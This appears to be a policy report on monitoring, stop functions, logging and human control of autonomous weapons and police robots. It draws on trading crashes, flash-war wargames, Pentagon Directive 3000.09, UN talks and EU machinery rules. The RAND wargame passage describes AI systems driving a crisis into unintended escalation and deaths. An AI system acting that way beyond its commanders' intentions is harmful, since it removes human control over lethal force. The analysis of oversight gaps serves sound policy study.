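When Knight failed, the SEC already required brokers to check orders against limits before sending them. It had adopted the rule in November 2010, and Knight's own review had concluded that the firm complied. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data, but it fixed only that fault and did not review its controls as a whole.

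Limits work better when they block an order automatically than when they only warn the trader. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion, and dismissed a pop-up containing hundreds of warnings. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reported in 2024 that the bank's controls had blocked $255 billion of the order. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order.

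Since 2018 the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Such a shut-off would have been appropriate for Knight Capital's problem, but firms rarely publicise using one, so it is hard to judge how well it works.

Evidence on market-wide trading pauses is mixed. During the 2010 Flash Crash, the American pause did not start because it required a 10% fall. American exchanges now halt all share trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index. They did this four times in March 2020, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time, though it might have done so without a pause. China introduced a similar system in January 2016 and abandoned it after four trading days, two of which it had cut short. Many analysts thought that investors had rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from doing so. A military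 pause with a known threshold could similarly encourage a commander to strike before it begins.

Synchronised clocks help investigators but do not prevent a crash. The regulators released their main findings on 30 September 2010, almost five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. American brokers must now keep the clocks they use for order records within 50 milliseconds of official time. Clocks that accurate would be enough to establish who fired first in the encounter between the patrol boats, where each response takes 0.8 seconds.

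### Could robots start a "flash war"?

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues in *Army of None* (2018) that rival robots could interact in ways neither side had foreseen, and that the fighting could spread before people understood what was happening. He thinks this risk is greater in war than in financial trading, because opponents hide their algorithms and try to deceive each other, and no outside authority can stop both sides.

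RAND, an American research institute, explored the danger in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It imagined a future crisis in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies had all deployed large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, gives a move-by-move account:

- On an AI system's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.
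- China then began unrestricted submarine operations, which sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
- Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths.
- China launched a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew after suffering casualties.

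RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation, but few of the steps in this account depended on speed. When allied warships set their missile defences to full autonomy, China only watched. Japan and the United States later sank the submarine after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable. The account is better evidence that people misread a machine's decisions and that they attack uncrewed vehicles more readily than crewed ones.

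The wargame also suggested that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and the forces exposed to attack are mostly machines. Japan and the United States came closer to this arrangement than China did, but they lost the initiative to China. RAND calls its study exploratory. The outcome of a wargame depends on who plays it. There was also no matching game with ordinary weapons, so nobody can tell whether the players would have escalated without the automated systems.

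*Algorithmic Stability*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that nobody had properly tested claims about flash wars. In 2023, CSIS researchers ran crisis games with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They randomly gave some players an estimate of a rival's AI capabilities and left the others uncertain. The two groups' first-round choices did not differ significantly, and most players combined military measures with diplomacy or other pressure.

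This is weak evidence against a flash war. With about 15 people in each group, only a large difference was likely to show up. The rival's moves followed a script and the players had time to discuss their answers, so no automated system could react to another. CSIS also doubts that any senior leader would hand over all decisions to an algorithm during a crisis, but the patrol boats' encounter involved no handover at the time because their commanders had approved the rules beforehand.

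The evidence on whether automated systems cause escalation is mixed, according to The Forge, an Australian defence website, which notes that one analysis predicting escalation was largely conceptual. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame between AI players and argues that researchers still do not know why such players escalate. The Flash Crash shows that automated systems can set off a spiral in a market. Whether armed robots would set off a similar spiral depends on their rules, most of which nobody outside the armed forces can examine.

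### What can replace a common exchange?

The main objection to copying the controls used in financial trading is that two rival armed forces have no equivalent of an exchange that can halt them both. But each side can apply some measures to its own robots without such an authority.

Keeping systems far enough apart can give a supervisor time to prevent the first reaction. B's boat responds only to vessels that turn towards it within 1 kilometre. If the boats approach each other at a combined speed of 30 metres a second, they cover 240 metres in 8 seconds, so a supervisor alerted when they are 1,240 metres apart could change course just before B's rule applies. For a missile flying at 600 metres a second, the same 8 seconds would require 4.8 kilometres beyond the range that triggers a reaction, so separation works much better for patrol boats than for missiles.

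A pause gives a person time to interrupt the sequence. If A's boat had to wait 10 seconds before jamming a radar, its supervisor would have 2 seconds to spare. The boat might be hit while it waited, which is easier to accept when nobody is on board. After Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft in June 2019, President Trump cancelled a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of a drone. A similar pause could kill the crew of a ship under missile attack, so commanders should base the length of a pause on what the system protects.

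Incident agreements set rules for encounters in advance, but many existing ones do not suit robots well. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports the findings of Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander at the Center for a New American Security. Some agreements require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as posting lookouts, and others cover only ships and aircraft with crews. Shugart tested possible new rules in a wargame of a future South China Sea crisis. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China rejected or broke them.

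Shugart argues that this would have little downside, because the United States would probably program its vehicles to behave that way anyway. The growth formula supports his argument, provided that American restraint outweighs any Chinese overreaction. Publishing the rules also helps the other side predict a robot's behaviour, although an enemy may learn from them how close it can safely come. It would make sense to publish how a robot avoids collisions but keep the conditions for firing secret.

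A direct line between governments could help once an incident has begun. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a series of talks, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. As of early October, the channel had no track record. The phrase "AI incidents" leaves unclear whether the channel covers armed robots.

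Earlier hotlines between the United States and China have failed when relations were worst. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. An answered call would still take minutes, too long to stop the patrol boats from firing, but it could stop each government from treating the first exchange of fire as a deliberate attack and ordering a second. For that to work, the officials on the call need the boats' records within minutes and the authority to tell the other side what went wrong.

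## What do military rules require?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The laws of war apply to them as they do to any other weapon, but contain nothing about runtime monitors, logs or response times. Armed forces set these details in their own policies, and the United States has one of the most detailed public ones.

### What the Pentagon's directive covers

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a version from 2012. It binds the whole department, including the armed services, from the design of a weapon to its use. The department can rewrite the directive because it is not a law, but under a law passed in December 2023 it must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days.

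The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force, so it would apply to the hypothetical depot robots that fire nets at drones. It excludes mines, cyber weapons and unarmed vehicles. It would therefore not cover the patrol vehicle in the earlier examples, which carries no weapon but could kill someone it hit at 20 metres a second. The vehicle's unit would have to rely on other safety rules.

### Human judgment without approval of each engagement

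The central rule is that a weapon's design must let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve every engagement. Nor does the department ban weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, since the directive sets out how to obtain approval for them. A commander can exercise the required judgment before release, when deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon.

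Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, has criticised this standard since the first version appeared. It wants the United States to require "meaningful human control" over the selection and engagement of targets, and it considers "appropriate levels of human judgment" too vague and weak to guarantee that.

The American government answered this criticism in a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The government argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation, and that computers perform some functions better than people. In its view, human judgment concerns how, when, where and why people use a weapon, and does not require manual control.

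The government is right that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon. A ship's crew with seven seconds to stop a missile needs a different arrangement from a unit sending drones over a town. But this doesn't answer the complaint that the standard is vague. The department decides what is appropriate for each weapon and does not normally publish its reasons, so outsiders can hardly ever show that it chose wrongly. It could keep the flexible standard and still state, for each weapon, which decisions a person must make and how long before the weapon takes effect they must make them.

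### Limits, tests and records

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

Suppose a commander releases a loitering munition for 30 minutes over 20 square kilometres. If the time runs out while jamming prevents the munition from requesting an extension, it has to break off. If it were jammed in the tenth minute, it would not have to break off, because it would still be within its limits. The rule therefore works like a single long permission. It sets no maximum length for that permission and mentions no cap on the number of engagements, although a commander could include one among the "operational constraints" that the weapon must also respect.

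Testing must show that weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour. When a software change gives a fielded weapon a new operating state, the department's chief operational tester can order separate tests of that state.

Displays must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Such a display might have prevented the second Patriot shootdown of 2003.

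The directive requires clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. It also incorporates the Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. It is unclear how this applies to a munition flying without a radio link. Software that ends the mission when it detects a fault might satisfy the principle, but it would not act on faults it could not recognise. The only requirement resembling a deadline applies to operator-supervised weapons, whose operators must be able to intervene before damage becomes unacceptable.

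The directive's rules on records are general. A weapon's technology and data sources must be transparent to the relevant staff, who must be able to audit and explain them. The department's chief operational tester sets standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service. The directive does not specify what each weapon must log, how long units must keep the data, or who outside the unit should hold a copy. A robot could plausibly comply without recording the age of its camera images, which was the clue to why the depot robot fired near a guard.

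The directive also requires a "monitoring regime" for any weapon that needs senior approval. Staff must watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could lead to failures. This work might take weeks or months. The directive does not require a runtime monitor, which checks the weapon's commands as it issues them. Engineers may well need one to enforce the limits on time and area, but the directive leaves that choice to them.

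### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon allows human judgment, stays within its limits, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and has passed a legal review.

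A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially", so a drone whose software is updated every few weeks could change a lot over many small updates without any one of them triggering a review.

Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
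- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles and ships against objects, when attacks come too fast or in too great a number
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles against objects
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers

The table applies these exemptions to hypothetical weapons.

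| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that net drones over an occupied depot, with guards able to stop them | Probably not | They defend a base against objects |
| The same robots, choosing intruders to fire at | Yes | The exemptions cover defence only against objects |
| A crewed ship's gun on automatic fire, with a supervisor at the switch | No | It defends a crewed ship |
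| An uncrewed patrol boat that fires at other boats to protect itself, with a supervisor who needs 8 seconds to stop it | Probably yes | A stop that slow may not count as supervision |
| A loitering munition that hunts tanks by itself | Yes | It attacks, and nobody supervises it |

The patrol boat is the hardest case. In the earlier example of two rival navies, both sides had opened fire within 3.2 seconds, but a stop command took 8 seconds to arrive. Such a boat needs senior review if officials apply the definition of supervision strictly, but it is exempt if they accept any stop switch as supervision, even though senior officials ought to examine the risk of boats reacting to each other. The department must document its decision that a weapon is exempt before development and again before fielding.

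Commanders in the field must get approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way its exemption doesn't cover. For example, a general could not use a gun approved for defending a base to attack a village without further approval.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive's other requirements, including those on testing and human judgment, still apply under a waiver. The directive sets no time limit on waivers.

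These rules make it clear who approved a type of weapon, but less clear who released a particular one. The directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons to do so with care and within the law, but it does not require units to record a named person for each release.

### The overdue update

President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026 ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. As of 4 December there was no known report of a new text, so the 2023 version is the latest publicly known. The memorandum also restricts companies' power to disable military AI.

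The Pentagon cleared the 2023 directive for public release, so issuing an update without announcing it would be a change of practice, though it could have done so. The White House also wants the directive reviewed every year. Annual reviews may suit a fast-moving technology, but they give weapon makers less stable rules to design for.

Two definitions in the memorandum may indicate what the update will contain. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control to accomplish a lawful objective. Only individuals can belong to it, so neither a program nor a company can hold command authority. The definition of controllability, which the White House requires of national security agencies' AI systems, covers monitoring a system's operation and outcomes, and correcting the system when needed.

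Neither definition includes a time limit. Suppose a robot strikes the wrong vehicle at midnight, and its supervisor finds the error in the log at eight the next morning and withdraws the robot from service. The supervisor has monitored the outcome and taken corrective action, so the robot could count as controllable even though nobody could have prevented the strike. The updated directive could close this gap by requiring officials to state, for each weapon, whether correction is possible before the weapon takes effect and, if not, which limits set in advance take the place of correction.

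The memorandum also gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Those methods could affect weapons more than a change in the directive's wording would, but some may be classified. The memorandum binds the agencies but creates no right enforceable against the government in court.

### What the new targeting doctrine changes

The US Joint Staff also approved a revision of its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026, without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the text, which is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that a new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous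 systems".

Commanders are expected to follow joint doctrine unless circumstances justify an exception, but a chapter about the future is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon. Directive 3000.09 already allowed fully autonomous weapons after senior review, so the chapter changes what officers are likely to expect more than what they are allowed to do. Those expectations can still affect purchases and training. The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and needs "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not supply any.

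A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is hard to reconcile with the Phalanx gun, which does both when set to automatic fire. The official may have been using "AI" to mean only newer software, or may have counted switching the gun to automatic as the critical decision. Under either reading, the official was not promising that a person will approve each shot. The conflict is partly one of terminology, since the Department of Defense avoids the term "in the loop" in its own directive.

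### Faster approval of counter-drone weapons

Many of the robots most likely to outpace their supervisors are defences against drones. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to get these defences to troops sooner. The memo speeds up the department's approval process but does not change the rules on their operational use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

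Lawyers should now finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. When tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials will issue interim or conditional approvals while the paperwork continues. If an official does not answer a request within 30 days, the requester must inform the defence secretary's office.

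An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's centre for counter-drone work. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version of the guidance, dated 5 November, has officials record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrections were minor and mainly changed which lawyers handle the reviews.

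Counting the risk of delay is sensible, because a base without defences may lose people while it waits for approval. But refusing takes more paperwork than approving. An official who refuses must defend the decision in writing to a body whose job is to spread these weapons, so a tired or junior official may find it easier to approve. Requiring an equally short signed statement of the risks with each approval would correct this with little extra work.

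The memo matters because Directive 3000.09 does not require senior review of operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases against drones. For many of these weapons, the safety and legal reviews that Hegseth wants to speed up are the main checks before use. A review from a remote desert base should not be reused for a base beside a civilian airport, even if the equipment and its use are identical, because a recogniser that is nearly always right where most aircraft are hostile can be wrong more than half the time where almost none are.

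### Who will command the robots?

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. A four-star officer would lead it, and it would build and provide autonomous and robotic systems for all the services, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The United States has 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a type of task, and last added one in 2019.

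The team setting it up, called Project Agincourt, issued a memo on 30 November with these target dates, as Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported:

| Date | Target |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces, and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress about the command's powers |
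| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

The command's powers remain unsettled. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", or powers like those of the Army or Navy, and the memo lists buying equipment among the subjects for Congress. A new combatant command also needs authorisation in law. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act.

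It is also unclear whether the new commander would hold engagement authority. The approved mission is mostly to build and sustain uncrewed forces with industry, but it also includes delivering "persistent combat power". If the command only supplies robots, the regional commander who receives them would decide when they may use force. If it also operates robots in other commanders' regions, the two headquarters must settle in advance who may authorise a strike and who may stop one, because otherwise each could assume that the other is monitoring the robots.

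Directive 3000.09 makes the service secretaries, the head of Special Operations Command and the directors of defence agencies responsible for designing and testing autonomous weapons. The new command is not on that list. If the command starts to develop weapons before the update appears, the Pentagon should name the official responsible for testing them.

### Britain, NATO, China and Russia

In its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, Britain's Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that would identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase leaves as much room for interpretation as the American wording does, so the two countries differ more in tone than in substance. The ministry does not insist on constant supervision, and cites the defence of a ship against hypersonic missiles as a case in which a weapon may have to fire faster than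 a person could react. Ministry rules from 2024 also require senior officers to take responsibility for AI in their parts of the organisation.

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. They include traceability, clear human responsibility, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are a political commitment, and most NATO forces belong to the member states, so each state has to turn them into its own orders. Allies could therefore operate side by side with robots that have different fallbacks and keep different logs. A commander of a mixed force should check before a mission that one stop command will halt every country's robots.

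China told the UN talks in 2022 that it considered some autonomous weapons unacceptable, and listed five features of such weapons: they are lethal, act without human control throughout their mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, adding an off switch would make it acceptable, even if no one could use the switch in time. A ban based on this definition would affect few weapons that any state is likely to want.

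Russia and the United States both argue that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report from March 2026 carried by ThePrint. Russia has also told the UN talks that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Neither China nor Russia has published rules as detailed as Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot compare their diplomatic statements with the orders their forces follow. American practice is also only partly visible, but outsiders can check a US weapon programme against the published directive.

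### What the UN experts agreed

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new rule. A group of government experts worked for three years on the elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and finished on 5 September 2026.

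Earlier versions of the experts' working draft were stronger. Under the December 2025 version, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, with exceptions for small numbers used in training or to develop countermeasures. The version that diplomats discussed in March 2026 referred to a "chain of human command and control" and stated that responsibility cannot pass to machines. Stop Killer Robots campaigns for a treaty, and its *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the point about responsibility but added that meaningful responsibility depends on meaningful human control.

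A draft of the final report, dated 7 July by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, came close to requiring an audit trail. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, noted that one paragraph required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Another paragraph set out four measures for human judgement and control.

The final report still describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that compliance with international law requires human judgement and control, and restricts weapons that cannot comply, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But the experts removed the earlier references to traceability, predictability, reliability, explainability, design and development. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for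 insisting on weaker text.

Removing design and development from the rules may do as much damage as removing traceability. Engineers have to build in a recorder, a two-way stop link or an independent monitor before a weapon leaves the factory, so rules that apply only to use come too late to require them. A commander who receives a weapon without these measures can do little about it.

States also disagree about what the remaining words mean. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control of a weapon. The report and the American directive are compatible on this point, since a commander could exercise judgment before releasing the weapon under either.

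### The November Review Conference

The convention's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported having binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters.

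After overnight talks, the parties agreed early on 21 November to spend two more years working on an autonomous weapons instrument. The experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

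Both assessments are reasonable. The experts previously had to develop only "elements" of an instrument, and now they must draft the instrument itself. But they must do so by consensus, so the states that weakened the September report can weaken the next text in the same way. In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, but a majority of that size counts for little in a forum where one objection can block agreement.

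Accounts differ on who opposed the proposed approach. Khaama Press names the United States, Russia and Israel. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian article relaying The Guardian, reports that Russia led the opposition and obstructed the talks from the first day. It describes the United States as reluctant to accept a binding treaty but willing to look for a compromise, and China as supportive of a new protocol or open to one. It counts European and NATO states among the supporters but also lists Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, so the positions of these three countries are uncertain.

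Even if the experts succeed, the earliest realistic date for binding rules is 2029. The experts have until late 2028 to finish, and a new protocol to the convention takes effect six months after 20 states accept it. It then binds only the states that have accepted it. States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty and might well stay out of this one too.

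### Monitoring, logs and stop functions compared

None of these texts sets a maximum time for a stop command to take effect or lists the fields that a military robot must record. Those that mention stopping or records leave the engineering to whoever builds or buys the weapon. In the table, "not reported" means that press accounts of the text do not mention the measure.

| Text | Whom does it bind? | Monitoring | Records | Stop function | Named authority |
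|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Defense Department | Staff watch for changes that could cause failures | Auditable technology and data sources | Procedures to deactivate functions | Posts that approve types of weapon |
| NSPM-11 | National security agencies | Operation and outcomes | None specified | "Corrective action", with no deadline | A chain of individuals |
| April 2026 targeting doctrine | Guides American commanders | People expected to monitor AI | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
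| Counter-drone memo | The Defense Department | Not reported | Delays and refusals of approval | Not reported | An owner for each approval step |
| British policy of 2022 | The Ministry of Defence | Human involvement that suits the context | No log specified | No response time set | Clear human responsibility |
| NATO principles | Nobody legally; members have made a political commitment | Ability to detect unintended consequences | Traceability, in general terms | Ability to disengage or deactivate | Clear human responsibility |
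| UN experts' final report | Nobody | Human judgement and control, in general terms | Traceability removed | No response time set | Humans remain responsible under existing law |

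## What rules apply to police, border and guard robots?

Robots used by police forces, border agencies and security companies come under a mixture of aviation law, product-safety law and local rules on police equipment, and some fall outside all three. The Pentagon's directive does not bind these organizations. Most of these robots watch and report instead of using force, but a heavy one can still injure someone by running into them.

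### What do these bodies use?

Police in several American cities send a drone to an emergency before officers arrive. Chula Vista, in California, started such a programme in 2018. The drone flies to the address while a remote pilot at the police station operates its camera and describes the footage to the officers on their way.

On the Mexican border, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses surveillance towers made by Anduril. When a tower's radar detects movement, its camera turns towards the source, and software classifies it as a person, a vehicle or an animal. An agent then decides how to respond. In 2022, the Department of Homeland Security also described a trial of four-legged patrol robots.

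The K5, made by the American company Knightscope, is an unarmed wheeled robot that patrols places such as shopping centres and car parks. New York's police tried one in the Times Square subway station from September 2023 until early 2024.

| Deployment | Who is in charge | Robots per person | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chula Vista's drones | A remote pilot | One, unless federal regulators waive the limit | Video; the department publishes the time, place and purpose of flights |
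| CBP's towers | The agent who receives the alert | Not given in CBP's 2020 announcement | Images of what the tower detects |
| New York's K5 | An officer who walked with it | One | Video, but no sound |

Even a slow guard robot can act faster than its supervisor. In 2016 a Knightscope K5 guard robot weighing about 135 kilograms collided with a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Stanford, California. His parents said it knocked him down and ran over his foot. The company said the robot had swerved to avoid him and he had run into it. At its top speed of roughly 1.3 metres a second, a K5 reaches a child a metre away in less than 0.8 seconds. A remote supervisor could not have intervened in that time, so the child's safety depended on the robot's own sensors and brakes.

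### Flying drones out of sight

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally requires a drone's pilot to keep it in view and grants waivers for longer flights. Its proposed Part 108 rule would make flights beyond the pilot's sight routine. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. It had not done so by 3 December, and the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the text since July. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that the transportation department's chief of staff said that month that the final rule would be very close to the public proposal.

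The proposal covers public safety flights at or below 400 feet (about 120 metres), according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Smaller, lower-risk operations would need a permit, and larger or riskier ones a certificate. For certificate holders, the fact sheet lists an operations supervisor, who would be responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who would watch the flights and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, but the government could check their criminal records.

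According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), flight coordinators would give drones high-level commands through automated systems instead of flying them. Industry groups objected that this effectively rules out a traditional pilot. In the terms used for weapons, the coordinator would be "on the loop". A coordinator who can only tell a drone to wait, land or return has fewer ways to correct a mistake than a pilot with a joystick, though one person could not fly several drones by hand at once.

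The FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones at once case by case. This is sensible because, as with the OFFSET swarm, no single number of drones suits every mission. If 20 police drones each needed a 40-second decision every 10 minutes, one coordinator would fall steadily behind, so a police department should base its application on its busiest hour.

Drones would rely mainly on automation to avoid other aircraft. They would have to give way to every crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position. Some aircraft that do not broadcast would have to give way to drones, although AVweb lists exceptions, such as near airports. If a helicopter without a transmitter and a drone fly towards each other at 60 and 20 metres a second, the distance between them shrinks by 640 metres in the 8 seconds that a supervisor might need to notice a problem and send a command. The helicopter's pilot may not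 see a small drone until it is much closer than that.

The proposal would not allow flights over large open-air gatherings such as concerts and sporting events. Police often want aerial views of these events, so they would need some other authorisation.

Operators would have to record each flight's time, route, altitude and purpose, and the names of the people assigned to it. They would also have to report any loss of control or communication to the FAA. These records would show that a drone hovered over a house at 22:14 and who was on duty, but not necessarily whether the coordinator or the software chose to stop there, or what the camera was filming. The rule is meant to keep aircraft safe, and a police department that wants a full audit trail would have to add those details itself.

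### Who may authorise a police robot to use force?

In the best-known American cases, the robots were remotely controlled, not autonomous. Dallas police used one to kill a man in 2016, and San Francisco considered arming robots in 2022.

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas, then took cover in a college building. After hours of negotiation and gunfire, police chief David Brown approved a plan to kill him with a bomb-disposal robot. Officers attached about half a kilogram of explosive to the robot, drove it close to Johnson by remote control and set off the charge. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

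Police chief Brown did not need a special policy on armed robots, because the police relied on the ordinary law of deadly force. He also had time to consider the decision to use deadly force, so the case does not support letting a robot make it. He was able to turn an unarmed robot into a weapon within hours, without the kind of prior technical review that the Pentagon requires for autonomous weapons.

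A California law passed in 2021 requires a local elected body to approve a written policy before police use certain military equipment, including robots. On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that would have allowed police to kill with robots as a last resort. Only a few senior officers could have authorised it. A week later, after protests, the board barred such use for the time being and sent the issue back to a committee.

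Requiring a senior officer's approval works in a siege that lasts for hours, but there would be no time to get it if a robot had to fire within two seconds. The requirement would in practice keep police from using force that quickly. The San Francisco case also shows that elected politicians can withhold engagement authority in advance from the whole police force, including its chief.

The California law requires police to report each year on how they used the equipment, any complaints and the results of internal audits. However, it covers uncrewed vehicles that are "remotely piloted", so a department could argue that it does not apply to a robot that steers itself. That reading would exempt the robots that most need scrutiny. The state could close the gap by adding the word "autonomous".

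Other states set different limits. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, but not less lethal ones, such as tear gas. New York City requires its police to publish policies on surveillance technology. That requirement can cover a patrol robot's cameras, but it does not determine whether the robot may use force. Because these laws mostly address drones or surveillance, a police ground robot may face fewer limits than a drone carrying the same device.

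### Stopping and supervising machines in Europe

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's Machinery Regulation, has more detailed rules on stopping a robot than the public military texts do. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to AREA (2026), a European trade association. Most machines must have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode, and releasing the stop must not restart the machine. If a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for their stop controls. A similar arrangement makes sense when one supervisor hands a robot to another, so that either can stop it.

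A lost network connection must not create a hazard or prevent the machine from carrying out a stop command it has already received. The hypothetical patrol vehicle that drove on for a kilometre while its radio was jammed would probably fail this requirement if people were on its route.

The European Union does not require an emergency stop that would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. It also treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, so a guard robot cannot rely on one to make up for poor obstacle detection.

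The regulation also requires self-driving machines to have a supervisory function, which must alert a remote supervisor to dangerous situations and let the supervisor stop the machine or bring it to a safe state. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive. The regulation sets no response time for supervisors and no limit on how many machines one person may watch, so it could permit one guard to watch 30 robots without being able to help two of them at once.

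Manufacturers must make it possible to keep a log of interventions and of each safety-software version for five years after its upload. If a machine's safety software learns or changes its own behaviour, data on its safety decisions must remain available for a year. National authorities can request these records to check that the machine meets the rules. People injured by the robot have no similar right under the regulation.

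None of these protections apply to weapons or to machines "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". A police force that buys an ordinary commercial guard robot would probably still get them. It is less clear whether they apply when a force adds its own cameras and loudspeakers to a commercial robot, or whether a border agency's robot serves "police purposes". Buyers can avoid the problem by requiring the same stop and record functions in the contract.

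### Logging and human oversight under the AI Act

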